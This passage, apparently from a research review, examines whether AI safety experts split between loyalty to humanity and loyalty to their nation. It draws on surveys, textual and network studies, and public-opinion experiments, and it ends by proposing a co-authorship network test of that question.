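These answers are forecasts, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both predict that governments will not sign it. The council also recruited respondents from its own members and from partner institutes abroad, and many of them are better described as readers of AI safety advice than as people who write it. Of those who gave details, 84% lived in North America, 41% were 65 or older and only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science.

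Two older surveys came closer to asking the right people or covering the right subject. In late 2022, 107 of 229 specialists answered Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which asked about their overall plan for surviving the arrival of powerful AI and about 53 possible goals for funders. The organisation offers the results only on request. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 524 machine-learning researchers placed high trust in international organisations. Even this does not measure loyalty, because an American could trust the United Nations for serving humanity or for having served America well.

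### Studies of the field and its texts

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* studies the field as a community instead of adding up individual opinions. It argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community with shared values, and it examines four places where members form and spread their ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

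The shared values come largely from effective altruism and from longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to future generations. Both are broadly cosmopolitan. But the paper defines the community by its connection to these ideas, so it cannot show whether experts without that connection share its values. The study would exclude a retired general who fears losing control of AI but has never visited the community's forums. The paper is good evidence of a cohesive core, but it largely leaves out the people most likely to have national loyalties.

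On Kalish's account, the experts' failure to get their way does not show that they disagreed. Peter Haas expected divided experts to lose authority, but Kalish attributes the experts' lack of influence to a conflict between their aims and great-power competition, which led governments to pass them over. His case studies cover the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. In China, some of the experts held positions in official institutions, but policy still put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish's period ends before the disputes over pacing and the Pentagon, so his study cannot show whether those disputes divided the experts.

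In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then recorded how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

Most of the expert texts, including the 2023 extinction statement and three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, presented humanity as what needed protection. Aschenbrenner's essay instead had a national framing, as Gideon Futerman had already argued. So experts were using both framings by 2024. But the study cannot show how common each was, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected influential texts rather than randomly sampling experts.

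The government texts show how much a speaker's job can affect the wording.

| Share of all coded passages | Biden's executive order on AI | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Both documents came from official bodies with a duty to the United States, so loyalty does not explain the contrast well. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the contrast comes from the institutions' different tasks, and perhaps also from the politics of the administration in office. An expert who moved from one body to the other would probably write differently without any change in loyalty.

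They also found that national wording can accompany policies that protect everyone. A government trying only to protect its own citizens might make AI companies prevent their models from helping with biological weapons, which would also make people abroad safer. A researcher who coded only the phrase "national security" would miss this.

### Two camps and two statements

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark says the field has already split into Camp A, which thinks someone will inevitably build superintelligence and wants its own side to do so first, and Camp B, which opposes any race to build it. People from both camps, including Amodei and other company heads, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tegmark invited the chief executive of every leading American AI company to sign the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and none did.

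This is the best available evidence that a coalition split, but it did not split between people loyal to humanity and people loyal to the nation. A member of Camp A may want a company to win rather than a country, and Camp B can include retired American military leaders who want to protect the United States from a machine that nobody can control.

Readers gave Tegmark several reasons for not signing. One, who evidently works at OpenAI, thought the wording was too vague and feared that a prohibition would drive AI development into secrecy. Another had signed in 2023 and liked the demand for scientific consensus, but didn't want public opinion to decide such matters. A third wanted global coordination but thought that a fairly responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. These are all disagreements about facts or procedure, and none depends on putting America first. But these are only forum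 comments, and the people who stayed silent may have had other reasons.

Tegmark also says that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments and Camp B binding rules. Amodei doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because he wants to build powerful AI but has asked for a law that could block dangerous models. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls the division into camps counterproductive, and some of Tegmark's readers feared it would turn into real factions. One supporter replied that the 2025 statement was usefully breaking up an alliance between people who wanted opposite things.

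Researchers could learn more from the signatures than they have so far. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official, signed both statements, but nobody appears to have published a full count of the people who did, or asked those who signed only in 2023 why they didn't sign the 2025 statement. Some may have been afraid to. Tegmark reports that an employee of a top AI company would have signed in 2025 but worried about the effect on their career. But the reader from OpenAI believed that employees there would not be harmed for signing.

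Tegmark invited people with this worry to promise privately that they would sign if a certain number of colleagues did. The number of such promises would roughly measure how much fear distorts the public lists.

### Whether national wording persuades the public

Experts who describe AI as a contest with China often assume that Americans respond to this. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the assumption in a 2018 survey experiment with 2,000 Americans, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. All participants read that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three messages:

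- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- An arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Only the message quoting Musk had a clear effect. It led to a 27% drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. Neither the nationalist message nor the one about common humanity changed opinions much. People may respond more to a claim about danger than to an appeal to loyalty. But the messages quoted different people, and some participants may have been reacting to Musk or Hawking themselves.

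Many participants did not see military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives. Support for one had almost no relationship to support for the other (correlation of –0.05).

Later surveys found a similar mixture, though none tested messages. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. Yet the arrangements they most often chose for managing very capable AI were multinational and public-private partnerships, although "none of the above" was the most common single answer. People who cared more about American leadership were somewhat more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above".

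Wanting America to lead and fearing a Chinese lead were also partly separate attitudes. The correlation between them was 0.56, so each statistically accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the other. Surveying experts with the same questions would help distinguish those who want their own country to lead from those who only fear another country leading.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that, when made to choose in April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Experts who use nationalist language to please the public may therefore have misjudged public opinion, although the officials they advise may still respond to such language.

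### Jobs, funding and security clearances

An expert's employer or donors may explain a public position better than loyalty to humanity or to the nation does. The story that China is racing to superintelligence is an example. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations connected with the United States created and promoted nearly all of it. This is what one would expect if American interests were behind the story, but Americans also write a large share of everything about advanced AI, so their nationality alone proves little.

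Donors do not divide neatly by loyalty either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) comes from a RAND centre that works on the security of America, its allies and the world as a whole. The centre's donors include Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others close to effective altruism. RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces much of the AI safety field to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its network. A split may therefore be hard to see, because two organisations that disagree about whom to protect have a reason to stay on good terms if they apply to the same foundation. But people also stay together for reasons other than money. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* notes that the FTX Future Fund, a large source of grants, dissolved after the cryptocurrency exchange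 behind it went bankrupt in 2022, and the community carried on.

The effect of security clearances on what AI experts say is harder to study, and no published research appears to measure it. The American government normally grants clearances only to citizens and examines applicants' foreign contacts. An expert who hopes for a government post therefore has a reason to avoid writing papers with Chinese colleagues, even if they value all people equally. Someone with a clearance may also base a view of China on information they cannot disclose.

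### A test that could settle the matter

The best model for a direct test comes from research on a different division, between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as bias, while safety researchers put more emphasis on loss of control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the two groups are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They then classified authors by the keywords in their papers and mapped who had written with whom.

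Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random many times while leaving the network unchanged. In the real network, a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author. With shuffled labels, the figure was 21.5%, so the two groups were further apart than expected by chance.

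The connection between the groups looks fragile mostly because of the general shape of the network. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups, but the figure was still 52.9% when the group labels were shuffled at random. Also, 51% of authors had used keywords from both fields, so many did not belong clearly to either side.

A study of the two loyalties could follow the same method in four steps:

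1. Choose experts from several countries by what they do, such as testifying, advising a government or publishing on severe AI risks. Selecting them through effective altruism or one think tank would decide the result in advance.
2. Code their statements separately for values, factual beliefs and wording. At least two people should do this without knowing the speaker's name or employer, and should read Chinese statements in the original.
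3. Map joint papers, joint signatures and shared projects before and after a dispute that separates the two loyalties.
4. Compare the result with shuffled labels.

Classifying experts by their values would be the hardest step, because keywords cannot do it. A researcher would need passages in which experts say what would change their minds. Where there are none, an anonymous survey could ask about hypothetical cases, such as whether an American expert would mind if France took the lead. It could also offer half of the experts an agreement that keeps America ahead and the other half an equally safe one that lets China catch up. If support were much lower in the second group, some of the experts must care about more than the danger of an accident. A follow-up question could then separate those who fear Chinese rule for everyone's sake from those who want America in front.

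Joint signatures need to be weighted by the number of names on the document. A report by three authors creates three pairs of people, but a letter with 1,000 signatories creates 499,500 pairs, most of them people who have never met. If each pair on a list of *n* names counts for 1/(*n* − 1), each person gets a total weight of 1 from each document they sign. A pair from the report would then have a tie of one half, and a pair from the letter about a thousandth.

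The share of ties that fall within a group also depends on the sizes of the groups. If 80% of experts had cosmopolitan values and all experts chose partners at random, 68% of ties would still be within a group (0.8² + 0.2²). A share of 70% would therefore not be a sign of a split, but 90% would be a strong one.

Even if 90% of ties were between experts with the same loyalty, the experts might not be choosing each other for that reason. People mostly write with colleagues, so if companies hire more patriots than universities do, co-authors will tend to share a loyalty anyway. Researchers could control for this by shuffling the loyalty labels only among experts who have the same kind of employer, live in the same country and hold similar views of the danger. They would then check which relationships ended after the dispute.

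| Ties break mainly between experts who | The likely cause |
|---|---|
| Agree about the facts but have different values | Loyalty |
| Share values but disagree about the facts | Beliefs about AI or China |
| Have different employers or donors, whatever they believe | Jobs and money |
| Share values and beliefs but use different wording | Reputation or party politics |

The disputes of late 2026 would be suitable to study, but joint papers can take a year or more to appear, so the results might not be clear until 2028. The data would also exclude classified reports, so experts who work mainly for defence agencies would look more isolated than they are.

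Roytburg and Miller could publish their data because nobody is likely to suffer for studying bias instead of loss of control. But a public list that labelled a Chinese scientist as more loyal to humanity than to China could put that person in danger. Researchers would have to keep the individual labels secret and publish only group results.
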